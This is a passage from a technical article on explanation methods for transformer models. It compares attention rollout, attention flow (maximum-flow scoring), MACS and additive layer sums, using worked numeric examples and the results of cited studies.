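At 11 layers, the scores for any two output positions differ by at most 0.0015 in total. The measured coefficients are only about 1.4 to 1.6 times those for uniform attention, so the scores in these models converge across output positions nearly as fast as in the uniform case. The speed depends largely on the weight of one half given to the skip connection. Biccari and colleagues also prove that this weight keeps any single layer's coefficient from falling much below one half when there are many tokens.

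Training changed the common row. In randomly initialised models, the column scores were almost equal, with a total distance of about 0.018 from a uniform row at every depth. In trained models, the distance was between 0.13 and 0.16, so a measurement's score differed from an equal share by roughly 15% on average. The experiment didn't compare the coefficients of trained and random models, so it can't show whether training speeds up the collapse. If attention in the random models was as even as their scores suggest, they should collapse at about the same rate as the trained ones.

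$R^2$ stayed between 0.68 and 0.70 at all depths, so the models predicted equally well while their rollouts collapsed. This is weaker evidence against the rollouts than it may seem, because these models average the final hidden states of all positions before making a prediction and could still predict well if those states had become identical. A better test would use a model that can predict well only if its hidden states differ across positions.

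### A collapsed rollout in a model that has not collapsed

DINOv2-L, the image model with nearly identical rollout rows, allows that test. Rola reports in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* that its rollout, averaged over 512 images, has a coefficient of 0.0022. If the hidden states mixed as the rollout describes, all image patches would have nearly the same representation. But people use DINOv2's patch features to label individual pixels and estimate depth across a scene, and neither would work if those representations were nearly the same.

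The collapse therefore comes from the rollout rule, not the model. Rollout leaves out the value projections, the MLPs and the normalisation steps. It also misrepresents DINOv2's skip connections, because the model multiplies the output of each attention block and MLP by learned factors.

One might suspect that the theory exaggerates how little each layer mixes or how much. For a single layer, Biccari and colleagues proved an upper limit on the coefficient after averaging with the identity:

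$$\kappa\!\left(\tfrac12 I + \tfrac12 A\right) \le \tfrac12\bigl(1+\kappa(A)\bigr)$$

Rola worked out that the two sides are equal if, in at least one of the pairs of tokens whose attention rows are furthest apart, each token attends to itself at least as strongly as the other attends to it. When this condition fails, the limit can be far above the actual coefficient. For example, if two tokens attend only to each other, their rows don't overlap, so the coefficient of $A$ is 1. Averaging with the identity turns both rows into (0.5, 0.5), which lowers the coefficient to 0, but the limit is still 1.

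Random matrices satisfy the condition only 24–30% of the time. Trained encoders, which let every position attend to every other, vary widely. The shares below count each combination of one input and one layer, and cover only the tokens for image patches, words or table columns:

| Model | Share of cases where the limit is exact |
|---|---|
| DINOv2, three sizes | 99.9–100% |
| RoBERTa and DistilBERT, language models | 99.7% and 100% |
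| DeiT-B, image classifier | 91% |
| ViT-B/16, image classifier | 64% |
| FT-Transformer, for tables of data | 11–44% |

Special tokens such as CLS and separators cause most of the failures in DINOv2 and the language models. With these tokens included, the shares fall to between 82% and 97%. These failures are often small, though. In ViT-B/16, the median failure overstates the attention-dependent part of the limit by 3.7%.

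Even when the limits for single layers are exact, their product can be far above the coefficient of the full rollout. For DINOv2, this product averages 0.44, 0.36 and 0.065 for the small, base and large models. The actual coefficients of their average rollouts are 0.093, 0.075 and 0.0022, which are 5 to 30 times smaller. Part of this gap comes from averaging over images, which can only lower the coefficient, and the rest comes from multiplying the layers. The coefficient of the finished rollout is a better test of whether it still distinguishes between output positions, because a large product of layer coefficients doesn't rule out a collapse.

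### The first token in left-to-right models

In a left-to-right model, the common row puts all the score on the first token. This token can attend only to itself, so a random walk that reaches it never leaves. Walks at other tokens keep reaching it, because softmax gives every permitted position some attention.

In a two-token example, the edge from the second token to the first is 0.25 in every layer after averaging with the identity. The matrix for each layer has the rows (1, 0) and (0.25, 0.75). The second token receives attribution only through the path that stays at its own position, so its score after $L$ layers is $0.75^L$, which is about 0.03 after 12 layers and 0.0001 after 32.

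The same thing happens when no head gives the first token extra attention. In the earlier example of three tokens with equal attention to every available token, going from 2 layers to 12 changes the scores to 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that this collapse is unavoidable for products of attention matrices without skip connections if the model's weights stay within certain bounds. Limiting each position's attention to a window of recent tokens slows the collapse but doesn't stop it. If every position, including the first $K$, can attend to all of the first $K$ tokens, the score ends up spread over those $K$ tokens.

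Adding layers moves the peak of the combined score toward earlier tokens even when each layer favours recent ones, because more layers allow longer chains of short steps. Some models multiply the attention weight by $e^{-m}$ for each extra position of distance. Wu and colleagues show that after $t$ layers the combined score in such models peaks about $t/(e^m-1)$ positions before the readout position. With $m = 0.5$, the peak is about 18 positions back after 12 layers and 49 after 32.

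Trained models don't behave as this theory predicts. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) measured each position's influence in ten language models with 28 to 80 layers, using the size of the gradient of the predicted token's probability, averaged over many texts. In many of the models, influence was high at both ends of the text and lower in the middle.

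They trace the difference to the skip connection. Let $\lambda_\ell$ be the share of layer $\ell$'s output that comes from attention, which rollout fixes at one half. Under assumptions like those of Wu and colleagues, they prove that the first token takes everything if the sum of $\lambda_\ell$ over infinitely many layers is infinite. If the sum is finite, later tokens keep some of the score. Any fixed positive share leads to collapse, so including a skip connection doesn't prevent it by itself. Real models have finitely many layers, and for them the question is how large the shares are. Herasimchyk and colleagues estimate them from the sizes of the hidden states $X_\ell$ and the attention output $U_\ell$:

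$$\lambda_\ell = \frac{\lVert X_\ell\rVert + \lVert U_\ell\rVert - \lVert X_{\ell-1}\rVert}{2\lVert X_\ell\rVert}$$

If the old hidden states have size 10 and attention adds something of size 2 at right angles to them, attention's share is 0.11. Using a share this small instead of one half makes a large difference over many layers. Suppose the second of two tokens gives half its attention to the first in every layer. After 32 layers, the fraction of the second token's score that goes to its own input is 0.0001 with a share of one half and 0.19 with a share of 0.1.

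Herasimchyk and colleagues compared three rollouts that used the same attention edges and differed only in this share. They calculated how far the scores would have to move, as a fraction of the text's length, to match the measured influence. On texts of 256 tokens, the average distance was 0.62 without skip connections, barely lower at 0.60 with a fixed half, and 0.09 with measured shares. They got nearly the same result when they measured influence by blanking out tokens instead of using gradients.

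The advantage was less consistent on texts of 2,048 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B, the measured shares reduced the distance from 0.55 to 0.05, but for BLOOM-7B they reduced it only from 0.15 to 0.14. The study averaged over many texts and, for some models, removed the effect of content on attention. Its results therefore show only that rollout can predict which positions tend to matter, not that it can predict which words matter in a given sentence.

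To test the explanation more directly, Herasimchyk and colleagues multiplied the attention output in every layer of six models by 0.8 or 1.2 and predicted how influence at the start and end of the text would change. All 24 predictions had the right direction, although four of the measured changes were too small to rule out chance. Most changes were smaller than predicted, which makes sense because the rollout kept the original attention weights while the model's could change.

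Some of the bias towards early tokens is real. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived a formula for a long text in which every position attends equally to itself and everything before it. Without skip connections, the score at a fraction $x$ of the way through the text, relative to an equal share, is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\left(\ln \frac1x\right)^{L-1}}{(L-1)!}$$

With six layers, a token 1% of the way through the text gets about 17 times an equal share, while one in the middle gets about a thousandth of an equal share. Skip connections give the last token an extra score through the path that stays in its column. In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model, gradient sizes had a rank correlation of 0.99 with Chowdhury's formula including skip connections. The network is therefore biased towards the start of a text even before training. A rollout shouldn't remove this bias completely,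 but a fixed-half rollout exaggerates it until little else remains.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that trained models avoid mixing their tokens too much partly by attending heavily to the first one. That token's value vector is usually short, so a head with nothing useful to add can attend to it and leave the other positions nearly unchanged. Rollout counts this attention as a large transfer of information, so it collapses faster even though the model is mixing its tokens less.

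Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, object more generally that attention-based methods show how information is routed rather than its influence on the prediction. The results with measured shares partly address this objection for averages over many texts, but it still applies to individual sentences.

### Multiplying the direct attention instead

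One response to these problems is to stop summing over all paths. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, argue that this sum collects noise in deep models. Influence from distant tokens weakens as it passes through many layers, hidden states become more alike, and softmax spreads attention more thinly over longer texts. Rollout adds up a huge number of these weak contributions, which can hide the few strong ones.

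Their alternative, the Multi-Layer Attention Consistency Score or MACS, looks only at direct attention from the current output position to each input position. In every layer, it takes the largest weight that any head gives to input position $j$. It then multiplies the results across layers:

$$C_j = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(0.8\,\max_h a^{(\ell,h)}_j + 0.2\right)$$

The 0.2 prevents one layer with no attention from reducing the whole score to zero. While the model generates an answer, MACS also spreads attention to previously generated tokens evenly over the input.

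The product gives higher scores to tokens that receive attention in many layers. Suppose that one token gets a weight of 0.3 in each of three layers and another gets 0.9 in the first layer and 0 in the other two. Both receive 0.9 in total, but the first scores $0.44^3 = 0.085$ and the second $0.92 \times 0.2^2 = 0.037$. The product could be a poor choice when a model attends to a word in only one layer and carries the information forward in its hidden state.

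Lan and colleagues tested MACS with Llama 3.1-8B on 350 questions whose answers appear in an accompanying text. They measured how well each method ranked the answer's tokens above the rest of the text, using the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. They also masked up to 20% of the tokens, starting with either the highest-scored or the lowest-scored, and measured how much the generated answer changed. The right-hand column gives the difference between the two results.

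| Method | Finding the answer | Difference when masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.113 | −0.006 |
| Attention rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| AtMan, which suppresses attention to each token in turn | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| AttnLRP, which passes scores back through the whole model | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 |

Rollout did little better than chance at finding the answer. Its memory use peaked at an average of 42.6 GB for the texts it could finish, compared with 18.0 GB for MACS and 16.1 GB for generating text without an explanation.

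Averaging the heads doesn't seem to be rollout's main problem here. Lan and colleagues replaced the maximum over heads in MACS with a plain average, so that it used the same kind of averaged weights as rollout but combined them differently. Its score for finding the answer fell only from 0.601 to 0.570.

The score for finding the answer is a limited test because it uses each method's best moment during generation, and because a method can point to the right passage without showing what the model used. The formula for MACS suggests that it overrates a first token that attracts attention in every layer, but the evaluation leaves out special tokens and the instructions, so it doesn't test this.

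MACS also has the problem that rollout was meant to solve, because it treats attention to position $j$ in a high layer as attention to token $j$. If the representation at "good" in "not good" already includes the meaning of "not", and the output position attends only to "good", MACS assigns no credit to "not".

AttnLRP's results are also evidence against the claim that summing over all paths ruins an explanation. AttnLRP passes scores through every layer and along all the connections between tokens, yet it almost matched MACS at finding the answer and did about as well in the masking test. Unlike rollout, it accounts for the value vectors and the MLPs and allows negative contributions. Rollout's poor results may therefore have more to do with these omissions than with the number of paths it sums.

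## Attention flow and the maximum-flow rule

Attention flow, Abnar and Zuidema's other rule, starts from the same averaged matrices as rollout but treats the edge weights as capacities. A token's score is the largest amount that can flow between the token and the readout position, so extra layers don't shrink it the way they shrink a product of fractions. In the two-token example where rollout gives the second token about 0.0001 after 32 layers, attention flow gives it 0.75, because every edge on the path that stays in that token's column has a capacity of 0.75.

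### Capacities, flows and cuts

A flow network is a graph whose edges have capacities, like a system of pipes of different widths. A flow assigns an amount $f_{uv}$ to each edge and has to meet two conditions. No edge can carry more than its capacity $c_{uv}$, and every node except the start (the source) and the end (the sink) must pass on exactly what it receives. This second condition is flow conservation. The maximum flow from source $s$ to sink $t$ is

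$$F(s,t)=\max_f \sum_v f_{sv}\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le f_{uv}\le c_{uv},\quad \sum_u f_{uv}=\sum_w f_{vw}\ \text{ for } v\ne s,t$$

Attention flow uses a separate calculation for each input token, with the readout position in the top row as the source and that token as the sink.

A cut is a set of edges whose removal leaves no route from source to sink. All flow must cross the cut, so no flow can exceed the total capacity of the cut's edges. The max-flow min-cut theorem states that the maximum flow equals the smallest capacity of any cut. One can therefore check a score by finding a flow of that value and a cut of the same capacity.

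In the running example, each route to a token goes through one position in the middle row, and no two routes to the same token share an edge. The maximum flow is then the sum, over the middle positions, of the smaller of the two edges:

| Token | Through a | Through b | Through c | Maximum flow | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | min(0.3, 0.7) = 0.3 | 0 | min(0.6, 0.15) = 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
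| b | min(0.3, 0.3) = 0.3 | min(0.1, 0.9) = 0.1 | min(0.6, 0.1) = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| c | 0 | min(0.1, 0.1) = 0.1 | min(0.6, 0.75) = 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.46 |

For token a, the 0.3 edge into position a and the 0.15 edge from position c to token a form a matching cut. Attention flow ranks the tokens c, b, a, while rollout ranks them c, a, b.

With three or more layers, adding up the smallest edge of every path can give too large a total, because paths can share edges. Suppose the readout position has an edge of 0.2 to position x, x has edges of 0.5 to two positions below it, and each of those has an edge of 0.5 to the token. The smallest edge on each path is 0.2, so the sum is 0.4. But both paths share the edge from the readout position to x, so their combined flow can be only 0.2. Abnar and Zuidema use a maximum-flow algorithm for this reason.

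### Limits instead of proportions

Tokens a and b swap places because the two rules treat position a differently. Rollout splits the 0.3 edge from c to that position into 0.21 for token a and 0.09 for token b. Attention flow can send the whole 0.3 to whichever of the two tokens is the sink. The three flow scores add up to 1.65, so they aren't proportions.

This has some merit because a head's value matrix can pick out one part of a hidden state and ignore the rest, so the head above might use mostly what came from token b even if token a supplied more of the total. Abnar and Zuidema also argue that both rules simplify the model so heavily that rollout's stricter accounting doesn't make it more accurate.

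An attention weight doesn't limit how much information a head can move, since a head with a small weight on a token can still write a large vector. A flow score of 0.5 means that half a unit could pass if attention weights were capacities. It isn't evidence that anything did pass or that it affected the prediction.

A token's rollout score never exceeds its maximum flow, which follows from the definitions. If one unit of flow moves down from the readout position and splits at every node in proportion to the edge weights, the amount that arrives at a token is its rollout score. No node receives more than one unit, so no edge carries more than its weight, which is its capacity. The part of this flow that ends at the token is therefore a valid flow to it, and the maximum flow must be at least as large.

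The other derivation puts a ceiling on the score with a cut at each end of the network. The edges leaving the readout position have a total capacity of 1. The edges reaching token $j$ have a total capacity equal to its column sum in the first layer. Therefore

$$F_j \le \min\Bigl(1,\ \sum_i (\hat A_1)_{ij}\Bigr)$$

In the running example, the column sums are 0.85, 1.3 and 0.85, so the ceilings are 0.85, 1 and 0.85. Averaging with the identity makes every column sum at least 0.5, so no token's ceiling is below 0.5.

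The skip connections also set a minimum flow. Content can travel down the readout position's column, cross to token $j$'s column at any layer, and continue down. Each edge that stays in a column has a capacity of at least 0.5, and the crossing edge in each layer has a capacity of half the readout position's attention to $j$. The flow is therefore at least 0.5 or half of that attention summed over the layers, whichever is smaller. In a 12-layer model, any token that gets an average of one twelfth of the readout position's attention must score between 0.5 and 1.

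This helps explain why flow scores often look nearly equal. Suppose a text has ten tokens and every position attends equally to all of them. After three layers, attention flow gives the readout position's own token a score of 1 and each of the others 0.95, while rollout gives them 0.21 and 0.09. Flow doesn't collapse onto the first token, as rollout does over many layers of a left-to-right model, but it can lose the differences between tokens. Abnar and Zuidema noticed that flow spreads scores over the most attended tokens without distinguishing sharply between them, and they suggest using it to find a set of important tokens.

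The levelling makes high scores hard to interpret. Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, wanted to know why translation models sometimes drop a negation. In one of their examples, a Chinese phrase meaning "unhappily" came out as "fortunately". They measured the attention flow from layers of the decoder, the part of the model that writes the translation, to the negation word in the original sentence:

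| Decoder layer | English to Chinese, translated | English to Chinese, dropped | Chinese to English, translated | Chinese to English, dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

The rank correlation between the flow and whether the model translated the negation was never stronger than 0.15. Tang and colleagues concluded that most of the information about negation had reached the decoder and that the errors had another cause. They may be right about the errors, but the flow scores are weak evidence that the information reached the decoder. They measure how much could have passed, and most words in a short sentence might score about as high. Comparing the negation with ordinary words in the same sentences would help settle this.

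### The widest path and the strongest path

Maximum flow is easy to confuse with two rules that use only one path. The widest path is the one whose smallest edge is largest, and its score is the capacity of that edge. The strongest path is the one with the largest product of edge weights. The running example separates all of these rules:

| Rule | Along a path | Across paths | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
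| Rollout | Multiply the edges | Add | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Strongest path | Multiply the edges | Take the largest | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Widest path | Take the smallest edge | Take the largest | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Maximum flow | Limited by the smallest edge | Combine without overfilling any edge | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Tokens a and b tie on their widest paths, but token b scores higher under maximum flow because its remaining routes carry 0.2 in total, compared with 0.15 for token a.

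*Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2023) explains when an algorithm can avoid listing all the paths. The two operations have to form a semiring, which mainly means that the operation along a path distributes over the operation across paths. For non-negative numbers, multiplication distributes over both addition and taking the maximum. The operations used to find the widest path also meet this condition. In each case, an algorithm can store one number per node and work through the graph once, in time proportional to the number of edges.

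Maximum flow doesn't fit this scheme, as the earlier example with position x shows: min(0.2, 0.5 + 0.5) is 0.2, but min(0.2, 0.5) + min(0.2, 0.5) is 0.4. The algorithm has to track how much flow each shared edge has already carried.

Du and colleagues applied the idea to gradients instead of attention weights. Their graph has an edge for every elementary operation in the model, weighted by its local derivative. Ordinary backpropagation adds the products of these derivatives over all paths. Replacing the addition with a maximum finds the strongest path. An earlier method had to list 40,000 paths for a two-layer network and could only approximate the answer for BERT. Unlike attention weights, derivatives can be negative, and multiplying by a negative number reverses the order of two paths. A search that keeps the signs therefore has to store the smallest product at each node as well as the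 largest.

Attention graphs also have no edges for influence that passes through the keys, the vectors that help determine how much attention a position receives. Du and colleagues traced the strongest gradient paths in a six-layer BERT, using 670 sentences in which a noun other than the subject could mislead the model about whether the verb should be singular or plural. The strongest path from the subject mostly followed the skip connections until the last layer, where it went through attention. There, 76% of the gradient went through the keys.

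The strongest path is a poor guide to an input's total contribution, because two strong paths with opposite signs could cancel, and many weak paths could add up to more than the strongest one. For attribution, the strongest path seems more useful as a description of one route than as a score.

### Cost and left-to-right models

Abnar and Zuidema give the computational complexity of attention flow as order $d^2n^4$ for $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, compared with $dn^2$ for rollout. Doubling the length of the text multiplies the bound for rollout by four and the bound for flow by sixteen. More recent maximum-flow algorithms have bounds nearly proportional to the number of edges, which is roughly $dn^2$.

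Attention flow's measured running times are manageable on short texts. In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) timed several methods on the sentence "although this dog is not cute, it is very smart." Their version of attention flow took 2.3 seconds, compared with 0.15 for rollout and 2.7 for integrated gradients. A single ten-word sentence doesn't test how running time grows with input length, and they name running time on long inputs as their method's main limitation.

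Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) extended attention flow to left-to-right models and encoder-decoder translation models in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*. For a left-to-right model, they keep only the edges the model allows and measure the flow from each token to the position that predicts the next one. For a translation model, they connect the top of the encoder to every decoder layer and use the attention between encoder and decoder as the capacities of these connections. For large networks, they suggest skipping or merging layers, or treating the pieces of a word as a single node.

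The first token also has an advantage under attention flow. In the earlier example of three tokens in a two-layer left-to-right model, with equal attention to every available token, the scores are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.67. The first token scores 50% more than the second, compared with about a third more under rollout.

Metzger and colleagues try to correct for position. They require that, if every edge had the same capacity $c$, every token would get a score of $c$. For token $m$ and the position that predicts token $n$, they divide the maximum flow by

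$$1+(O-(n-m))-m$$

where $O$ is the number of tokens in the sequence. This simplifies to $1+O-n$, which is the same for every $m$, so the printed formula can't change how the input tokens rank for a given prediction. With at least two layers and equal capacities, the maximum flow is $(n-m)c$, so a divisor of $n-m$ would meet their requirement. In the three-token example, it would give 0.17, 0.17 and 0.67, which removes the first token's advantage over the second. The last token keeps its lead because of its skip connections.

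Metzger and colleagues report that the first token contributed the most flow in GPT-2 and in DialoGPT, a conversational model, regardless of the text. They suggest that DialoGPT may have learned this from Reddit, where many messages are very short. That may play a part, but the shape of the graph gives the first token more flow even when attention is spread equally, and the correction as printed wouldn't remove that advantage.

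Attention flow can give a low score to a token that changes the prediction. In one example, a RoBERTa sentiment classifier gave "John is a good killer" an 89% probability of being negative. Adding a smiling emoji reduced this to 10% and raised the probability of "positive" from 1% to 59%. "Killer" had the highest flow of any ordinary token in both versions, while the added emoji had a low flow. Some heads had a flow of 1.0 to the emoji, so averaging the heads hid at least part of its effect.

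### The dispute over Shapley values

Several papers defend attention flow on the grounds that its scores are Shapley values, a concept from game theory. When a group of players earns a payoff together, let $v(S)$ be what a smaller group $S$ would earn without the others. A player's Shapley value is the average amount by which the payoff rises when that player joins, taken over every order in which the players could arrive. It is the only way to divide the payoff that meets certain fairness conditions, such as giving zero to a player who never adds anything and equal values to two players who always add the same amount.

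*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) treats the tokens in one layer as players and the total flow through them as the payoff. It computes a single flow for the whole graph. Because that flow is fixed and tokens in the same layer have no edges between them, blocking one token removes the flow through it and leaves the flow through the others unchanged. Each token adds its own flow to the payoff whichever other tokens are present, so that flow is its Shapley value.

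Metzger and colleagues objected that tokens without direct connections can still share limited capacity elsewhere. In their example, two tokens each have an edge of 0.5 to the same node, but only 0.5 can leave that node. Either token can supply the full 0.5 by itself, so adding the second contributes nothing. If one recomputes the maximum flow for each group, as the definition of $v(S)$ seems to require, a token's contribution depends on which tokens are already in the group.

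Ethayarajh and Jurafsky avoid this by computing the flow only once, but that causes the problem that Azarkhalili and Libbrecht raise. A single flow to all the tokens can reach the same maximum total in many ways. In the running example, every maximum joint flow from the readout position adds up to 1, and these are three of them:

| Joint flow | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring a | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
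| Favouring b | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Favouring c | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

Any of the tokens can rank highest, depending on which solution the algorithm returns. Rollout's scores of 0.30, 0.24 and 0.46 are another maximum joint flow. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht found the problem in practice by building the same network twice, the second time with the source and sink swapped and every edge reversed. For every sentence they tried, the total flow was the same in both versions but was divided differently among the tokens.

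This objection doesn't apply to Abnar and Zuidema's original scores. They calculate a separate maximum flow for each token, and the value of a maximum flow between two fixed nodes is unique even when the flow can be routed in several ways. The ambiguity arises only when a joint flow is divided among several tokens.

To get a single answer, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a log barrier, a term that penalises flows for being close to zero or to an edge's capacity. With $|f|$ for the total flow and $c_e$ for the capacity of edge $e$, their problem is equivalent to

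$$\max_f\ |f|+\mu\sum_e\bigl[\log f_e+\log(c_e-f_e)\bigr]$$

For any positive $\mu$, this problem has exactly one solution. As $\mu$ shrinks, the solution approaches a particular maximum flow that keeps edges from being nearly full or nearly empty where possible. In the running example, with the readout position as the only source, this limit gives scores of about (0.27, 0.24, 0.49). The ranking is c, a, b, as in rollout, whereas the separate flows give c, b, a. The barrier makes the scores reproducible, but it also helps determine the ranking, and nothing about a transformer suggests that information avoids nearly full or nearly empty edges.

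Azarkhalili and Libbrecht then prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values. The proof is correct, but it establishes very little. They compute the flow once and define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows:

$$v(S)=\sum_{i\in S} f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the flow through token $i$. A token adds $f_i$ to any group it joins, so its Shapley value is $f_i$. Any list of non-negative numbers can be turned into Shapley values this way. For example, the number of letters in a token is its Shapley value in a game where a group's payoff is its total number of letters. Metzger and colleagues use the same kind of game for their separate flows, and they call the result trivial.

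Rollout scores are also Shapley values in this sense, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky state that they can't be. Their impossibility argument for attention weights, which they extend to rollout, assumes a particular payoff based on the attention from each player. If any payoff is allowed, as in the results for flow, there is always a game whose Shapley values are the rollout scores.

A more informative version would recompute the maximum flow for every group of tokens. In the running example, tokens a and b together can receive 0.65, while either of them with c can receive the full 1. The Shapley values of this game are 0.225 for a, 0.25 for b and 0.525 for c. They are unique without a barrier and account for the competition for capacity. However, calculating them directly requires a maximum flow for every group, and 20 tokens form more than a million groups.

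Even these values would describe the attention graph, not the prediction. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that if a token has some flow in one layer and none in the next, the model must have extracted all the token's information about the label between those layers. But the fairness condition guarantees only that the token adds nothing to the flow. The token could still affect the label through the attention weights, which the graph holds fixed.

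They acknowledge that the payoff doesn't measure whether a prediction is correct but say that it reflects the model's confidence. It can't do so for a single readout position, because the total flow is always 1 when the capacities come from attention weights that sum to 1, however confident the model is.

### Capacities that depend on the class

Generalized Attention Flow, the method that Azarkhalili and Libbrecht built around the log barrier, also changes the capacities. They define three versions, all averaged over the heads:

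| Version | Capacity |
|---|---|
| AF | $\mathbb{E}_h(A)$ |
| GF | $\mathbb{E}_h\left[(\partial y_t/\partial A)^+\right]$ |
| AGF | $\mathbb{E}_h\left[(A\odot \partial y_t/\partial A)^+\right]$ |

AF uses plain attention weights as capacities, and GF uses the positive part of the class score's gradient. AGF's capacities are the same as Chefer and colleagues' edge weights, so AGF differs from their method mainly in how it treats skip connections and combines layers.

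With GF and AGF, the flow depends on the class. In the earlier one-head example, the AGF capacities for "negative" are 0.3, 0 and 0.1, so at most 0.4 can leave the readout position, and none of it can go through position b. For "positive", all of the flow has to go through position b. The ceiling of 1 no longer applies, because the capacities leaving a position don't have to add up to 1.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht connect one source to every position in the top row and one sink to every input token. An AF score therefore describes how much could reach all the output positions together, including those that a classifier never uses. GF and AGF avoid this problem by using gradients. If the classifier uses only the CLS token, attention from any other position in the last layer has no effect on the class score, so its gradient is zero and those edges have zero capacity in GF and AGF.

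None of the three versions adds the identity matrix for the skip connection, so they count content as staying at its own position only to the extent that the position attends to itself. This is a serious omission, because Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements of BERT showed that the skip connection carried much of the content.

On the sentence about the dog, AF spread its scores almost evenly and missed "smart", while GF and AGF highlighted both "smart" and "cute". When Azarkhalili and Libbrecht masked the highest-scored tokens, AGF had the best AOPC on four of five datasets and did better than AF on all five. AF and AGF both use maximum flow with the same barrier, so AGF's advantage must come from its capacities, not from the combining rule.

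## Additive rules and exact vector decompositions

Researchers use "additive" for two procedures. A layer sum scores each layer separately and adds or averages the scores. A vector decomposition splits every hidden state into one vector per input token, and these vectors add up to the hidden state. A layer sum leaves out most of the paths that rollout counts, while a vector decomposition keeps them all and records more about each one than rollout does.

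### Adding up the layers

The simplest layer sum adds the readout position's attention rows. In the running example, position c has the rows (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) in layer 1 and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) in layer 2, which add up to (0.9, 0.4, 0.7), so the ranking is a, c, b. From the same attention weights, rollout gave c, a, b and attention flow gave c, b, a.

Summing the edge weights that include the skip connection gives (0.45, 0.2, 1.35), and the ranking returns to c, a, b. Half of each layer's weight now goes directly to the readout position's own token, and the ratio between a and b stays the same.

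Published methods that sum over layers usually make the result depend on the predicted class. *Grad-SAM* (Barkan, Hauon and colleagues, 2021) multiplies each attention weight by the positive part of the class score's gradient and averages the results over all heads and layers. The survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) explains that negative gradients are dropped because they could cancel positive influence in the average. AttCAT, also covered in that survey, combines each position's hidden state with its gradient and its attention weights, then sums over the layers. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) first subtracts a reference hidden state, taken from an input that barely activates the class. It uses every layer because lower layers tend to hold details of phrases and higher layers more of the meaning.

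Summing gradient-based scores over layers counts the same content repeatedly. In a linear model without biases, multiplying each hidden state by its gradient and summing over positions gives the full class score at every layer. A sum over 12 layers therefore counts that score 12 times, and at each layer it attributes everything held at a position to the input token at that position, even if it came from other tokens.

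### Which paths a layer sum leaves out

Expanding rollout's product shows how it relates to a layer sum. Leaving out the factor of one half for each layer, two layers give

$$(I+A_2)(I+A_1)=I+(A_1+A_2)+A_2A_1$$

Call each step through attention a hop, even if the position attends to itself. The identity matrix $I$ is the path with no hops, which follows the skip connections all the way down. The sum $A_1+A_2$ holds the paths with one hop, and $A_2A_1$ holds those with two. Row c of each term in the running example is:

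| Term | Hops | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $I$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $A_1+A_2$ | 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| $A_2A_1$ | 2 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| All terms | | 1.20 | 0.96 | 1.84 |
| All terms, divided by 4 | | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

The last row is the rollout. The two-hop term gives more weight to token b because position c attends mostly to position a in layer 2, and position a attends mostly to token b in layer 1. A layer sum attributes that route to token a.

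With more layers, the product also contains terms with three hops, four hops and so on, and a layer sum still keeps only the one-hop term. How much this matters depends on the residual weight. If attention supplies a share $m$ of each layer's output, the paths with exactly $k$ hops through $L$ layers carry a total weight of

$$\binom{L}{k}m^k(1-m)^{L-k}$$

This is the chance of getting $k$ heads in $L$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $m$. For 12 layers, it gives:

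| Share from attention in each layer | No hops | One hop | Two or more hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as rollout assumes | 0.02% | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| 18.8%, the average measured in BERT-base | 8% | 23% | 69% |
| 10% | 28% | 38% | 34% |

Under half-and-half mixing, one-hop paths carry 12/4096 of the weight. A layer sum and a rollout then have almost no paths in common, so their rankings agree only if direct and indirect attention happen to give high weight to the same tokens. With 10% mixing, the paths that a layer sum leaves out carry only about a third of the weight, so the two methods can disagree much less. Adding layers lowers the one-hop share, which falls to 12% with 32 layers and 10% mixing.

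Grad-SAM resembles the gradient-weighted product of Chefer and colleagues. Both methods compute the same number for each edge because attention weights are never negative, and when these numbers are small, the product behaves much like a sum over layers. Grad-SAM also captures more than a sum of raw attention does, because an edge's gradient covers every route from that edge up to the class score. It is limited to one hop only below the edge, where it assumes that each position still holds its own token.

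In models that normalise before each block, such as GPT-2 and Llama, the last hidden state at the readout position is exactly the original embedding plus the outputs of every attention block and MLP at that position, so a sum over layers isn't wrong in itself. The mistake is to assume that what an attention block reads at a position came from the token there. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, describe a method called ALTI-Logit that avoids this assumption. It first uses a layer sum to divide the predicted token's score among the outputs of all the blocks, then uses a rollout, ALTI's matrix product, to trace the attention outputs back to the input. It doesn't trace the MLP outputs, so the MLPs' share of the score isn't attributed to any input token.

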